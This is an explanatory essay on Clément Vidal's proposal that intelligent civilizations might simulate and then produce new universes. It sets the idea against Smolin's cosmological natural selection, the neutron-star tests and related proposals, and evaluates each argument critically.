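# Clément Vidal on cosmological artificial selection: could intelligence reproduce the universe?

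## What is fine-tuning, and how did intelligence enter Smolin's answer to it?

Cosmological artificial selection is the proposal that intelligent civilizations might one day simulate possible universes, choose among them, and then produce a real one before their own universe runs down. Clément Vidal, a philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gave the idea its present name. He set it out in a 2008 book chapter, "The Future of Scientific Simulations", and in two papers in the journal *Foundations of Science* (2010 and 2012). His fullest statement of it is his doctoral thesis, *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which became a book in 2014.

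### Free parameters and the usual explanations

Vidal started from an old puzzle about the numbers in physics. Current theories do not predict some of the quantities they contain, such as the masses of particles, the strengths of the forces, and the density of matter in the early universe. Physicists call these quantities free parameters, and have to measure them and put them into the theories by hand. In *Computational and Biological Analogies for Understanding Fine-Tuned Parameters in Physics*, Vidal (2010) counts 31 across the standard models of particle physics and cosmology, following a 2006 tally by Max Tegmark and three co-authors. Many calculations suggest that if some of these numbers had been slightly different, no life, and perhaps no complex structure of any kind, would have formed. The term "fine-tuning" refers to this sensitivity and does not imply that anyone set the numbers.

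Only constants without units can sensibly enter such a calculation. The speed of light is about 300,000 in kilometres per second and exactly 1 in the units many physicists prefer, so a universe in which "the speed of light is different" may differ from ours only in the units used to describe it. Vidal follows the physicist Michael Duff in holding that changing a constant with units only changes a convention. A ratio of two masses has no units, so the electron's mass is 1/1836 of the proton's in every system of measurement. A universe with a different ratio would be physically different.

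The difference in mass between the neutron and the proton illustrates this sensitivity. The neutron is heavier by 1.29 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit physicists use for particle masses), or about 2.5 electron masses. Because of that surplus, a free neutron decays into a proton and an electron, and hydrogen is stable. If the difference were less than one electron mass, a proton and an electron together would outweigh a neutron, so hydrogen could turn into neutrons. Bramante and Raj (2024) note in *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes* that clouds of neutron gas would lose heat too slowly to form many stars. If the difference were instead a little over five electron masses, deuterium (one proton bound to one neutron), which is the first step towards every heavier nucleus, would fall apart, supposing the force that binds it stayed the same. The workable range therefore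 runs from about one electron mass to about five. Whether that is narrow depends on the comparison, since the upper limit is about five times the lower, but the whole range spans less than a quarter of one per cent of the proton's mass.

Four explanations are common. The values may be due to chance, a deeper theory may one day derive them, God may have chosen them, or there may be a multiverse, a large set of universes that actually exist and have different constants. In a multiverse, observers would find themselves in a habitable universe because they could not exist in any other, which is called observational selection.

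The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson favours the view that a deeper theory will explain the constants, and compares them with π, whose value looks odd but follows from geometry. Vidal partly agrees, and expects physics to derive many constants that now look arbitrary. But physicists have to measure their constants, while mathematicians can compute π from axioms, and he thinks something unexplained will remain in the initial conditions of any cosmological model.

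He objects to both chance and God as explanations because either would account for any set of numbers. He extends the objection to the multiverse, in which we are merely lucky to live in a habitable universe. This extension seems hasty, because a habitable outcome may be very improbable in a single universe, but a large and varied enough collection is nearly certain to include a habitable one.

The main problem with the multiverse is that it is hard to test. The physicist Lee Smolin argues that features life requires must hold wherever there are observers, so finding them confirms nothing. Features life does not require would vary at random among habitable universes, so nobody can predict them. The standard counterexample is Steven Weinberg's argument, made a decade before astronomers discovered dark energy, that the cosmological constant (which governs the accelerating expansion of space)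 should lie not far below the value at which galaxies could no longer form. In *A perspective on the landscape problem*, Smolin (2012) replies that this argument works only if that constant alone varies from universe to universe. If the size of the early density fluctuations also varies, the observed pair of values becomes improbable.

### Cosmological natural selection

Smolin wanted a set of universes about which he could make a testable prediction, and he took his model from biology. He published the idea in 1992 and followed it with a book, *The Life of the Cosmos*, in 1997. The idea consists of two hypotheses.

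General relativity implies that matter falling into a black hole ends in a singularity, where density becomes infinite. Smolin supposes that quantum effects make the collapse rebound, so that each black hole produces one new expanding region of space and time. He also supposes that the dimensionless constants in the new region differ from the parent's by a small random amount. Let p be a complete set of constants and B(p) the expected number of black holes made by a universe with those constants. *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories* (Smolin, 1997) defines a change in p as small if it is much smaller than the change that would noticeably alter B(p).

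As in population biology, universes with a high B(p) leave more offspring, and because the steps are small, the offspring have nearly the same constants and nearly the same fertility. After many generations, almost every universe sits close to a local peak of B(p). If ours is a typical member of the population, then changing our constants in any direction should reduce the number of black holes or leave it unchanged. Smolin claims only a local peak. In *The status of cosmological natural selection*, Smolin (2008) concedes that finding the highest peak would require knowledge of the whole space of possible universes, which nobody has.

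The way black holes form connects this to fine-tuning. Most known black holes are the remains of massive stars, which form in giant clouds of cold gas. Carbon monoxide cools those clouds, and carbon dust and ice shield them from ultraviolet light. Constants that favour black holes would therefore also favour carbon, oxygen and long-lived stars. Living things benefit from these conditions but play no part in creating them.

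Nobody has observed a rebound, or a change of constants inside one. Smolin instead proposed three tests of the idea's consequence, that our universe is at a peak of black hole production. The first concerns inflation, the supposed burst of very rapid expansion in the first instants. If separate parameters controlled the size of the density fluctuations and the amount of expansion, larger fluctuations could produce a great many early black holes without reducing the expansion, and our universe would not be at a peak. The second concerns the first stars. If massive stars formed abundantly before there was any carbon, the link between carbon and black holes would break. Bramante and Raj consider this prediction uncertain, since the James Webb Space Telescope has found unexpectedly bright galaxies at very early times. Smolin regarded the third test, on neutron stars, as the cleanest.

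### The neutron-star test

A neutron star forms when the core of a massive star collapses without becoming a black hole. Neutron stars above a certain mass cannot support themselves, so the lower that limit is, the more collapsing cores should become black holes.

Hans Bethe and Gerald Brown argued that kaons, short-lived particles containing a strange quark, would accumulate in the dense core and soften it, lowering the maximum mass of a neutron star to about 1.5 times the mass of the Sun. This happens only if the strange quark is light enough. Its mass has little effect on chemistry or star formation, so under Smolin's kind of selection, a population of universes should have evolved toward a mass low enough for kaons to accumulate. A neutron star too heavy to have such a core would mean that our universe is not at a local maximum of black hole production, because a lighter strange quark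 would give more black holes.

Smolin has changed his figure for the maximum mass of a neutron star. He began with 1.6 solar masses, and in 1997 wrote that a star of 2.5 would certainly refute his theory and that anything well above Bethe and Brown's limit would be troubling. In his 2008 status report, he could still write that all the well-measured neutron stars lay between 1.3 and 1.45. Brown, Lee and Rho (2008), in *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection*, put the mass that would threaten the theory at about 2. In 2010 radio astronomers measured the pulsar J1614−2230, a spinning neutron star, at close to 2 solar masses. Smolin responded in 2012 that newer calculations allowed kaon cores in stars of up to 2 solar masses, so the correct prediction was a maximum below 2. He added that a confirmed star of about 2.4 would contradict it.

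J1614−2230 has a current measured mass of 1.937 ± 0.014 solar masses, which rules out the original limit of 1.6 by about 24 standard errors. Heavier pulsars matter more for the revised limit of 2. *A NICER view of PSR J1614-2230* (2026) describes J0740+6620 as the heaviest millisecond pulsar confirmed by radio timing. Astronomers use a very clean method to find its mass, measuring how much the companion star's gravity delays the radio pulses, but the result of 2.08 ± 0.07 solar masses is only about one standard error above the revised limit.

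J0952−0607 is heavier, at 2.35 ± 0.11 solar masses according to Romani, Beleznay and colleagues (2025) in *PSR J0952-0607*. That is about three standard errors above Smolin's revised limit, and *Descalarization bursts from Galactic supramassive neutron stars* (2026) uses the same figure. Romani's team inferred the mass from the light of a faint companion that the pulsar is heating and evaporating. They used the Keck telescopes to measure the companion's brightness and velocity around the orbit, and had to discard several outlying velocity readings. They acknowledge the risk of relying on optical evidence. Another pulsar, J0348+0432, was estimated at 2.01 solar masses partly from such evidence, but radio timing has since lowered the figure to 1.806. They advise cautious theorists to rely on the radio masses.

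Romani and colleagues also list three other pulsars with evaporating companions above 2 solar masses: J1810+1744 at 2.11 ± 0.04, J1653−0158 at 2.15 ± 0.16 and J1311−3430 at 2.22 ± 0.10. The first is nearly three standard errors over the limit, though signs of a hot spot on its companion complicate the modelling. So the revised prediction is probably false, but the strongest evidence against it all depends on models of the light from heated companions. How much its failure would weaken the theory depends on how strongly the maximum mass of neutron stars affects the number of black holes, and estimates differ widely. The philosopher Rüdiger Vaas, in *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?* (1998), estimated that without kaon cores there would be at least ten times fewer black holes. Bramante and Raj expect only a small effect, because black holes left by stars range up to about a hundred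 solar masses and the disputed range at the bottom is narrow. They concede that on Smolin's own tests, taken at face value, one could call the theory refuted, but they prefer to replace the tests. They argue that a change that raises fertility in the short run may lower it over more generations, as when biologists added eggs to kestrels' clutches and counted fewer grandchildren.

That defence removes the prediction that made the theory attractive, because a nearby set of constants that gives more black holes would no longer count against it. Vaas made a related point in *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009), that a defender can always say our universe happens not to be typical. Smolin had considered a similar defence in 1997, that the strange quark's mass might not be free to vary by itself. He rejected it in advance as ad hoc unless some independently confirmed theory required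 it.

### Crane: civilizations that make black holes

In Smolin's account, intelligence is an accidental by-product of physics that suits black holes. Louis Crane, a mathematician at Kansas State University, proposed a role for it in 1994. He conjectured that successful industrial civilizations will eventually make black holes themselves.

Civilizations would make black holes mainly for energy. According to Stephen Hawking's theory, black holes radiate, and small ones radiate intensely, so a civilization that kept feeding matter to a small black hole could convert almost all of that matter into energy. Crane thought this would become attractive as the universe's hydrogen ran out. To make such a black hole, he suggested arranging gamma-ray lasers in a sphere about the size of a small asteroid and firing them all at its centre. New universes would be a by-product, but if each artificial black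 hole produced one, as Smolin supposes natural ones do, universes whose constants permit civilizations would have more offspring than otherwise similar universes without them. Selection would then favour constants that produce successful civilizations as well as stars and gas clouds. Crane called this the meduso-anthropic principle because universes and intelligences would produce each other in turn, as the two bodily forms of a jellyfish, the medusa and the polyp, do.

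He added that the conclusion holds, after enough generations, even if civilizations make only a few black holes as experiments. Numbers show what "enough" involves. Suppose that universes with civilizations leave 1% more offspring than the rest and begin as one universe in a million. The ratio of the two kinds then grows by a factor of 1.01 in each generation, and they reach half the population after

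n = ln(999,999) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390 generations.

They pass 99% about 460 generations later. As in biology, an advantage too small to notice in one generation eventually spreads through almost the whole population.

One per cent would still require a great deal of engineering. Alex Sicilia, Andrea Lapi and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the observable universe contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ black holes left by stars. One per cent of that is 4 × 10¹⁷, or an average of 400,000 artificial black holes per galaxy, assuming roughly a trillion galaxies. If only one galaxy in a million ever had a civilization that made black holes, each of those civilizations would have to make 400 billion.

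The calculation also assumes that every offspring of a universe with civilizations has civilizations too. Smolin's mechanism requires the constants to vary, so some offspring will presumably lose this trait. If the advantage is s and a fraction u of offspring lose the trait in each generation, the trait spreads only while (1 + s)(1 − u) exceeds 1. For small s and u, this means that u must be less than s.

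| Artificial black holes per 4 × 10¹⁹ natural ones | Advantage (s) | Generations from one in a million to half | Loss of the trait must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1% | about 1,390 | 1 offspring in 100 |
| 4 × 10¹³ | 1 in a million | about 14 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 550 trillion | 1 in 40 trillion |

The argument has a problem in the last row, which is close to Crane's "few experiments". The calculation assumes that both kinds of universe naturally make equal numbers of black holes. A random change in the constants that altered this natural output by one part in a billion would be negligible by Smolin's standard, but its effect would be forty thousand times as large as that of a million artificial black holes. Crane's principle therefore works only if civilizations make black holes on an industrial scale and constants pass from parent to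 offspring universes with very few errors.

### Harrison and Gardner: reproduction on purpose

In 1995 the cosmologist Edward Harrison also extended Smolin's theory, probably without knowing of Crane's paper. According to *The Beginning and the End*, he combined it with a question that Edward Farhi and Alan Guth had studied in 1987, whether anyone could create a universe in a laboratory. Farhi and Guth had found a serious obstacle, the need for an energy density far beyond present technology. Harrison supposed that more advanced beings would overcome it and make universes deliberately. He called this a natural creation theory, "natural" as opposed to supernatural, because the creators are themselves products of an earlier universe.

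Harrison objected that nothing in Smolin's theory selects for reproduction only the universes that organic life can inhabit. If universes reproduce only through deliberate creation, a universe without intelligent life has no offspring, and its kind disappears in one generation instead of dwindling over 1,390 generations. If natural black holes reproduce as well, deliberate makers still have to compete with 4 × 10¹⁹ of them. Harrison's version is also hard to test from inside a universe, because its main consequence is a universe suited to intelligent life, which observational selection in a multiverse also leads us to expect.

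The biologist Richard Dawkins also saw the gap in Smolin's theory. In a 1997 exchange with Smolin, he remarked that this kind of selection could explain a long-lasting universe but not one especially suited to life, unless living things regularly engineered daughter universes. He had not heard anyone suggest that they did.

James Gardner, a lawyer and science writer, centred a general theory on that suggestion, first in a 2000 paper and then in the book *Biocosm* (2003). His "selfish biocosm" hypothesis, named after Dawkins's metaphor of the selfish gene, holds that the universe reproduces through life and intelligence. Like Harrison, Gardner thought Smolin had left out heredity, since nothing in the theory explains why a new universe should resemble its parent. He proposed that intelligent life supplies it. Vidal later built on that criticism of Smolin.

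Gardner did propose a test. He argued in 2001 that if intelligence is a regular stage in the life cycle of universes, evolution should tend to reach it by many routes and should not depend on a single lucky accident. Evidence that human-level intelligence was a fluke would count against his idea much more than evidence that it arises easily would support it, because intelligence could also arise easily in a universe that nobody made and that will have no offspring.

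## How would intelligence reproduce a universe, on Vidal's account?

Crane, Harrison and Gardner used intelligence to explain why the constants suit life. Vidal put more weight on a practical reason for making universes, which is that our own will not support life for ever. In *The Future of Scientific Simulations*, Vidal (2008) treats this as a problem to solve. He maps it with a technique from business management that involves writing down an undesirable effect and looking for the change that would remove it. His argument has six steps.

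1. The universe is running down towards heat death, a state of maximum entropy in which no usable energy is left. This extrapolates well-tested physics over an enormous time.
2. No known scheme would let life continue in this universe for ever. This describes the present state of theory, and some theorists dispute it.
3. Computing power has grown exponentially for about a century and will keep growing. The past growth is evidence and the future growth is extrapolation.
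4. Science will therefore come to simulate whole universes. This is a much longer extrapolation, from programs that so far model only parts of one.
5. Such a simulation will either remain a simulation or become the plan for a real universe. This is a division of the possibilities and predicts nothing.
6. A real universe made in this way would let life continue there. This is a hope, since nobody knows how to make one.

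In 2008 Vidal concluded that intelligent civilization "will" produce a new universe. In *The Beginning and the End* he wrote "could", which suits the argument better because showing that an action would solve a problem does not show that anyone can or will take it.

### Is heat death still the forecast?

According to Vidal, the Sun will become a red giant in about 6 billion years. Life might then move to other stars, but galaxies will eventually run out of hydrogen to form new ones. He cites a 1997 estimate that even very massive black holes will have evaporated after about 10⁹⁸ years. Hermann von Helmholtz had predicted this kind of end for the universe in 1854, from the law that the entropy of an isolated system tends to increase.

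The long-term forecast depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of space. In the standard model of cosmology, its density never changes, so the universe expands and cools forever. Since 2024, measurements of galaxies by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona have suggested that dark energy changes and has recently been weakening. *Does DESI DR2 challenge ΛCDM paradigm?* (2025) says the standard model is still widely regarded as the best, but notes that DESI's first-year data favour changing dark energy at 3 sigma or more. *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (2026) cites a result of about 3 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3-sigma deviation about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually want much stronger evidence before announcing a discovery.

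Heat death therefore remains the leading forecast, with somewhat less confidence than in 2008. Even if dark energy faded to nothing, the universe could still expand and cool for ever. It would collapse only if dark energy started pulling space together, and measurements of the past cannot settle whether that will happen. Vidal's argument would still apply if the universe collapsed. He considered several other endings, including a "big crunch" and a "big rip", and held that none would let life as we know it continue indefinitely.

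### Could life stay where it is?

The measurements matter more for the claim that no scheme for survival works. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilization could live forever on a finite store of energy by hibernating for longer periods and using less energy over time. The arithmetic works in principle, because if each thought uses half as much energy as the one before, an endless series of thoughts uses only twice as much as the first.

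Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman raised serious difficulties for this scheme in 2000, and *The Beginning and the End* adds that the scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. With constant dark energy, space never cools below a certain minimum temperature, so the energy needed for a thought cannot keep falling. That obstacle would disappear if dark energy faded. Dyson replied to his critics that the core of the scheme holds if the thinking is analogue rather than digital.

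Another proposal relies on reversible computing. Erasing information always uses energy, but a computing step that erases nothing need not use any, so a computer built from such steps might run indefinitely. Krauss and Starkman objected that sophisticated thought has to erase information, and that no finite system can perform infinitely many computations on finite energy. Even if a finite digital computer could run forever, it would eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself, because it has a finite number of possible states.

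Vidal holds these schemes to a stricter standard than he applies to his own proposal. He rejects them on the basis of present physics, but present physics offers no established way to make a universe either. He also objects that they have no clear link with fine-tuning or the growth of scientific modelling. That may make them less interesting philosophically, but it doesn't affect whether they would help anyone survive.

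### From computing power to whole universes

Vidal relies on Moore's law for the growth of computing, and states it as a doubling of the transistors on a microprocessor every 18 months. At that rate, capacity would grow by a factor of 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in about 400 years. The growth must therefore stop very early on a cosmic timescale. Vidal accepts that physics sets a limit and, following the physicist Seth Lloyd, suggests that the ultimate computer would be a black hole.

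He also accepts that a complete simulation of our universe would not be useful, because it would be as complex as the universe and could not run faster. He bases a simpler approach on artificial life, a field in which researchers write programs to study "life-as-it-could-be". In Tom Ray's program Tierra, for example, digital organisms compete for processor time and memory. Vidal proposes studying universes in a similar way and calls this artificial cosmogenesis. Its "soft" branch simulates possible universes, and its "hard" branch would produce one physically.

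Simplification does little harm if the aim is to learn general principles, but it is riskier if someone intends to build the result, because the omitted details might determine whether the new universe ever contains life.

### Simulation or reality?

If civilizations can simulate whole universes, then we might be living in a simulation ourselves. Vidal had two objections to this idea. A simulation needs hardware, which has to exist somewhere. He also argued that the idea violates Leibniz's principle of the identity of indiscernibles:

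if, for every property F, F(x) ⇔ F(y), then x = y.

Vidal applied the principle that things sharing all their properties are the same thing to reality and the simulated universe in which we supposedly live. If we cannot distinguish the two, he concluded, they are identical, and the simulation hypothesis is useless unless someone finds a "bug" in reality.

This does not follow, because Leibniz's principle covers every property, including those nobody can detect. An expert may be unable to tell a perfect forgery from the original painting, but they are still two paintings, and Vermeer painted only one. Similarly, a simulated universe would have the property of running on someone's computer even if its inhabitants could never find out. The difference could matter a great deal to them, since someone might switch the computer off.

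The argument would also undermine Vidal's own case. If undetectable differences did not count, a simulation good enough to deceive its inhabitants would already be a real universe, and nobody would need to go on to make one. Vidal holds that a simulation, however realistic, remains a state of the hardware that runs it. Vaas (2009), in *Cosmological Artificial Selection*, pointed out that this hardware would eventually perish with the programmers' universe. A simulation therefore offers no escape from heat death, whether or not its inhabitants can tell they are in one.

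In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal dropped the Leibniz argument and called the simulation hypothesis "uninformative" because it makes no practical or theoretical difference. This is a better objection, but it applies only to what we can detect now. Vidal had also used the Leibniz argument against John Stewart, an Australian evolutionary theorist who had suggested that our universe might belong to a larger process. Stewart replied in *The Future of Life and What it Means for Humanity* (2009) that what living things can distinguish depends on their knowledge and technology, both of which may improve.

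### Breeding universes

Cosmological artificial selection is the other branch, in which intelligence makes a real universe. In 2008 Vidal described it as "artificial selection on simulated universes enhancing natural selection of real universes". In his 2010 paper, he wrote that selection among simulated universes would replace Smolin's natural selection. Under the 2008 wording, but not the 2010 one, the makers would still have to compete with natural black holes.

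A civilization would choose a set of laws, constants and initial conditions, simulate the universe that results, and check it for the features it wants. It would vary the set, keep the better results and repeat the process before producing a real universe. In Smolin's theory, every failed combination is an actual universe and the search takes many generations, whereas in Vidal's version a failed combination uses only computing time.

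| | Cosmological natural selection | Cosmological artificial selection |
|---|---|---|
| Where the variants exist | In real universes | In simulations |
| What decides between them | How many black holes they make | A civilization's choice |
| How offspring get their constants | From the parent, with small random changes | A civilization steers or sets them |
| Which universes have descendants | Those with black holes | Those with civilizations that make universes |

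The term "artificial selection" comes from animal breeding. Breeders do not design animals or understand all of their biology, but they can favour some traits over others. *The Beginning and the End* illustrates how fast this works by comparing the roughly 5,000 generations from wolf to chihuahua with the 200,000 from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. The comparison is loose because it does not show that the two changes were equally large. Dog breeders also need a real litter at every stage and can see how each one turns out, whereas Vidal's civilization would test universes only in computer simulations and then have to trust that the first real one would work.

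### What Smolin's theory leaves out

Vidal objects that cosmological natural selection makes life and intelligence incidental and that it lacks a mechanism of heredity. In 2008, his second objection was instead that the theory offers only randomness as a source of variation. That objection was weak, because mutations in biology are also random with respect to what an organism needs.

The complaint about life depends on one of Vidal's criteria for a good philosophical system, that it should resolve a broad range of questions. A theory that gives life a cosmic role addresses more questions, but that does not make it more likely to be true, and evolutionary biology is no worse for treating humans as incidental. Vidal partly conceded this in his reply to Vaas, where he wrote that Smolin's theory is much better as an explanation of the constants alone. He prefers his own because it also addresses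 the meaning of intelligent life and how it could survive.

The complaint about heredity, which Vidal took from Gardner, is stronger. Smolin assumes that offspring universes resemble their parents, and this is enough for the logic of selection to work, even without a mechanism. Darwin had no correct theory of inheritance either when he published *On the Origin of Species*. But a physical theory should eventually explain how that resemblance is inherited.

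To show where the gap lies, Vidal borrowed a comparison from Gardner and B. A. Baláz, who had also extended Smolin's theory to include intelligence. The comparison uses four components that the mathematician John von Neumann identified in a machine able to build copies of itself. The blueprint describes the machine, and the factory builds whatever the blueprint describes. The reproducer copies the blueprint so that the new machine has one too. The controller starts the copying and building, then separates the new machine from its parent.

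In a living cell, DNA is the blueprint, the cell as a whole is the factory, the machinery that copies DNA is the reproducer, and the regulation of cell division is the controller. For a universe, Vidal takes the physical constants as the blueprint and the universe as a whole as the factory. He finds nothing in Smolin's theory to serve as reproducer or controller. He makes intelligence the reproducer, because scientists work out the constants, and describes the controller as "a cosmic process, aiming at universe reproduction".

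That description of the controller gives a goal but no means of achieving it. The account of the reproducer combines two different tasks, reading the blueprint and copying it into the offspring. Physicists have measured the electron's mass very precisely, but nobody knows how to set it in a new universe.

The von Neumann comparison also fits badly with the breeding comparison. Dog breeders rely on a system of inheritance that dogs already have. If universes inherit their constants naturally, a civilization could breed them, but heredity would not depend on the civilization. Without natural inheritance, the civilization could not breed universes and would have to set every constant itself.

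### Would small changes ruin the offspring?

Vidal also argued in 2010 that Smolin's kind of selection is very unlikely to produce a fine-tuned universe. If black holes passed on the constants perfectly, universes could not evolve. If the constants changed slightly, the offspring would fail, because fine-tuning arguments hold that small changes do not lead to a viable universe.

Whether this is right depends on what "small" means. In a fine-tuning argument, a "small" change is small compared with the range of values a constant might conceivably have. Smolin means small compared with the change that would noticeably affect the number of black holes. For example, the mass difference between the neutron and the proton can lie between about one and five electron masses, and its actual value is about 2.5. Suppose it rose or fell at random by a hundredth of an electron mass at each birth. The nearer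 limit is 150 steps away, and a random walk takes roughly the square of that number, or 22,500 generations, to drift that far. Selection would keep removing the lineages that crossed that limit.

Smolin's universes could also keep reproducing even if most of their offspring were not viable. Suppose that each of the 31 free parameters independently had a 50% chance of leaving its viable range at every birth. Only one offspring in 2³¹, or about 2 billion, would be viable. But if each of the 4 × 10¹⁹ black holes left by stars in the observable universe produced one offspring, about 19 billion would still be viable. *The Beginning and the End* leaves open whether universes have enough offspring for Smolin's theory to work, but on these assumptions they would have more than enough.

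The answer would be different if some viable range were extremely narrow. In 2008, Vidal quoted an estimate by the physicist Paul Davies that changing gravity or electromagnetism by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be catastrophic for stars like the Sun. If universes had to stay within such a range, and births typically changed the value by up to 1%, only about one offspring in 10³⁸ would be viable, and 4 × 10¹⁹ births would not be nearly enough. Smolin avoids this problem by assuming that the changes are tiny, but no known physics guarantees this. Vidal's general claim is still too strong. It is also hard to reconcile with studies his own paper cites, which suggest that universes with very different constants could have long-lived stars or even life.

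### Why would anyone do it?

Vidal's main reason for intelligence to reproduce the universe is survival. Living things deal with ageing by reproducing, and he suggests that a universe could do the same. But its makers would not survive. In his commentary on Stewart, Vidal argued that no message could pass between a universe and its offspring, since they would lose all causal connection once the new one had formed. In *The Beginning and the End*, he thought it unlikely that the makers could move into the new universe, as Harrison had suggested. They would have to care about life continuing without them, as parents care about descendants they will never meet. A civilization that mainly wanted to save itself would have more reason to work on Dyson's scheme.

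Vidal answers people who think heat death is too remote to worry about by comparing it to climate change. Few people took climate change seriously a few decades ago. Better communications then made people aware of the planet as a whole, and governments began to act. He expects a better understanding of the cosmos to produce a "universal awareness" in the same way. The example shows that people can come to care about distant generations. But climate change is already doing harm and becomes harder to limit with each decade of delay, whereas a civilization could probably ignore heat death for billions of years and still have time to act.

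Stewart doubts that the motive would develop by itself. Evolution has given us desires that suited past environments, and once a single society covers a planet, no immediate competition forces its members to change them. They could use their technology to satisfy these "stone age" desires indefinitely. He thinks they would have to adopt evolutionary goals deliberately, before knowing whether universes reproduce. He agrees with Vidal that the threat of extinction would be a powerful motive, but most of his examples are much nearer in time, such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts.

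Stewart had described a hypothesis in which the tuning of universes becomes more effective with each cycle of reproduction. Vidal replied that this is unnecessary, because each universe only has to produce offspring that can reproduce in turn. He also objected that if universes improve, earlier ones must have been simpler, and their fine-tuning would still need to be explained. Stewart accepted that intelligent tuning cannot explain universes that existed before intelligence, but he did not think this ruled the hypothesis out.

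Vidal's position also weakens his reason for recommending simulation, which is that it could find well-tuned constants much faster than generations of black holes could. If every universe in the series is already as well tuned as the next, there are no better constants to find. Simulation would then serve only to catch copying errors, much as stabilizing selection in biology removes unusual offspring and leaves a species as it was.

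## Can simulations show how special our universe is?

In his 2010 paper, Vidal separated "soft" artificial cosmogenesis from the rest of his programme. Readers can accept it as a way to study fine-tuning even if they reject the idea that intelligence reproduces universes.

Simulation is meant to get around two limits that the cosmologist George Ellis has described. Cosmologists cannot rerun the universe, under the same or different conditions, to see what would happen. They also cannot compare it with other universes, because they can observe only one.

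Vidal (2012) asks two questions in *Artificial Cosmogenesis*. The first, which he calls robustness, is whether stars, life and intelligence would appear again if our universe started over. He adapts it from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's question about replaying "the tape of life". The second, fine-tuning, is whether universes as complex as ours are common or rare among possible universes. The answers could differ, since intelligence might arise in nearly every rerun of our universe but in almost no universe with other constants.

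A perfect rerun of the universe would only repeat what happened. To test robustness, a simulation therefore has to keep the constants fixed and vary chance events, such as quantum fluctuations in the early universe or meteorite impacts on planets. Vidal calls an outcome necessary if it appears in run after run, and contingent if it does not. To test fine-tuning, the simulation has to vary the constants too. The other universes need to exist only in a computer, so this research does not require a multiverse.

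### The Cosmic Evolution Equation

Vidal organizes both questions around a formula for the number of planets with intelligent life in a universe. He took it from Ellis, Ulrich Kirchner and William Stoeger, who had generalized the astronomer Frank Drake's equation for the number of communicating civilizations in our galaxy. Vidal calls his version the Cosmic Evolution Equation:

N = N_g · N_S · f_S · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i

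| Factor | Meaning | Knowledge of it in our universe |
|---|---|---|
| N_g | Number of galaxies | Astronomers can estimate it |
| N_S | Average number of stars per galaxy | Astronomers can estimate it |
| f_S | Fraction of stars suitable for life | Improving with discoveries of planets around other stars |
| f_p | Fraction of those stars that have planets | Improving in the same way |
| n_e | Average number of habitable planets around each of those | Improving in the same way |
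| f_l | Fraction of habitable planets on which life begins | Very uncertain |
| f_i | Fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence | Very uncertain |

The last two factors can outweigh everything known about the others. Suppose the first five multiply to 10²⁰ habitable planets. If one in a thousand produces intelligence, 10¹⁷ planets have intelligent beings. If the chance is one in 10³⁰, the expected number is far below one and we are an extraordinary accident. Because of observational selection, our existence does not settle how likely intelligence is.

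The formula lets researchers work on one step at a time. For example, Stanley Miller's 1953 experiment, which produced amino acids from a simulated primordial soup, bears on the step from habitable planets to life. Astronomers could also learn about robustness without a simulation if they found life elsewhere, since each independent origin would be a natural rerun of part of our history.

To study fine-tuning, Vidal extends the formula to an average over possible universes. In slightly tidier notation than his, the average is

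⟨N⟩ = ∫ N(m) f(m) dπ(m).

Here m is one possible universe and N(m) is its number of planets with intelligent life. The measure π sets how much each region of the space of possible universes counts, and f(m) is a probability distribution over that space. The 2012 paper leaves f(m) out of the integral, but *The Beginning and the End* includes it.

The factors have to be multiplied within each universe before averaging across universes. For example, one universe might have 1,000 stars and no planets, while another, equally likely, has 10 stars with two planets each. The average number of stars is 505 and the average number of planets per star is one. Multiplying those averages gives 505 planets, but the true average is 10, because the two universes have 0 and 20 planets.

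Even a correct average would not fully show how special our universe is. If one universe in a million had an enormous number of inhabited planets and the rest had none, the average would be high even though inhabited universes were rare. The share of universes in which N is at least one would be a better guide.

The formula also assumes that life begins on planets around stars, but a universe with neither might still contain unfamiliar complex structures. Vidal suggests looking for more general signs of complexity, such as local reductions in entropy or new ways of using energy. That would make the comparison fairer, though researchers would first have to agree on how much complexity counts.

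### How large is the space of possible universes?

Nobody knows how to choose the measure. The philosophers Mark Colyvan, Jay Garfield and Graham Priest showed how serious this problem is by considering a constant that could take any value from minus infinity to infinity. If equal intervals count equally, any finite range of values makes up a zero share of the whole. A finite life-permitting range would therefore have zero probability however wide it was, and the argument for fine-tuning would work just as well for very coarse tuning.

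Vidal's answer is to set an upper and a lower bound for every constant, "arbitrarily or not". The result depends on those bounds and on how the values between them are weighted. For example, the workable range for the mass difference between the neutron and the proton is about one to five electron masses. Suppose the possible values run from 0.001 to 1,000 electron masses. If equal intervals count equally, the workable range is 0.4% of the total. If equal ratios count equally, so that the step from 1 to 10 counts as much as the step from 10 to 100, it is about 12%. Both choices are reasonable, and no observation of our universe shows which is right.

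Raising the upper bound to 10,000 would cut the first figure to 0.04% without any change in the physics. The cosmologist Jean-Philippe Uzan noted more generally that our universe looks more fine-tuned as the space of possibilities grows. Any particular universe is a smaller part of a larger space. Complex universes as a group also become rarer, unless they are at least as common in the added region as in the original one.

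Ellis distinguishes four degrees of variation. The weakest changes only the constants, and a moderate variation might change the number of dimensions. A strong variation changes the forces or drops quantum theory, and an extreme one includes universes with magic or without logic. Vidal recommends starting with the constants, because physicists at least know what it means to change them.

The choice of outcome matters in a similar way. Universes with stars must be at least as common as universes with Sun-like stars, which must be at least as common as universes with mammals living near such stars. A claim of fine-tuning therefore has to specify what the universe is supposed to be fine-tuned for.

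### Changing one constant at a time

Most fine-tuning calculations change one constant and keep the others fixed. Vidal calls this a fallacy, because a second change might compensate for the first. A larger mass difference between the neutron and the proton would break up deuterium, for instance, but a stronger nuclear force might hold it together. John Gribbin and Martin Rees wrote in 1991 that adjusting a second constant generally creates three new problems for every one it solves. Vidal wants to use computers to test their claim.

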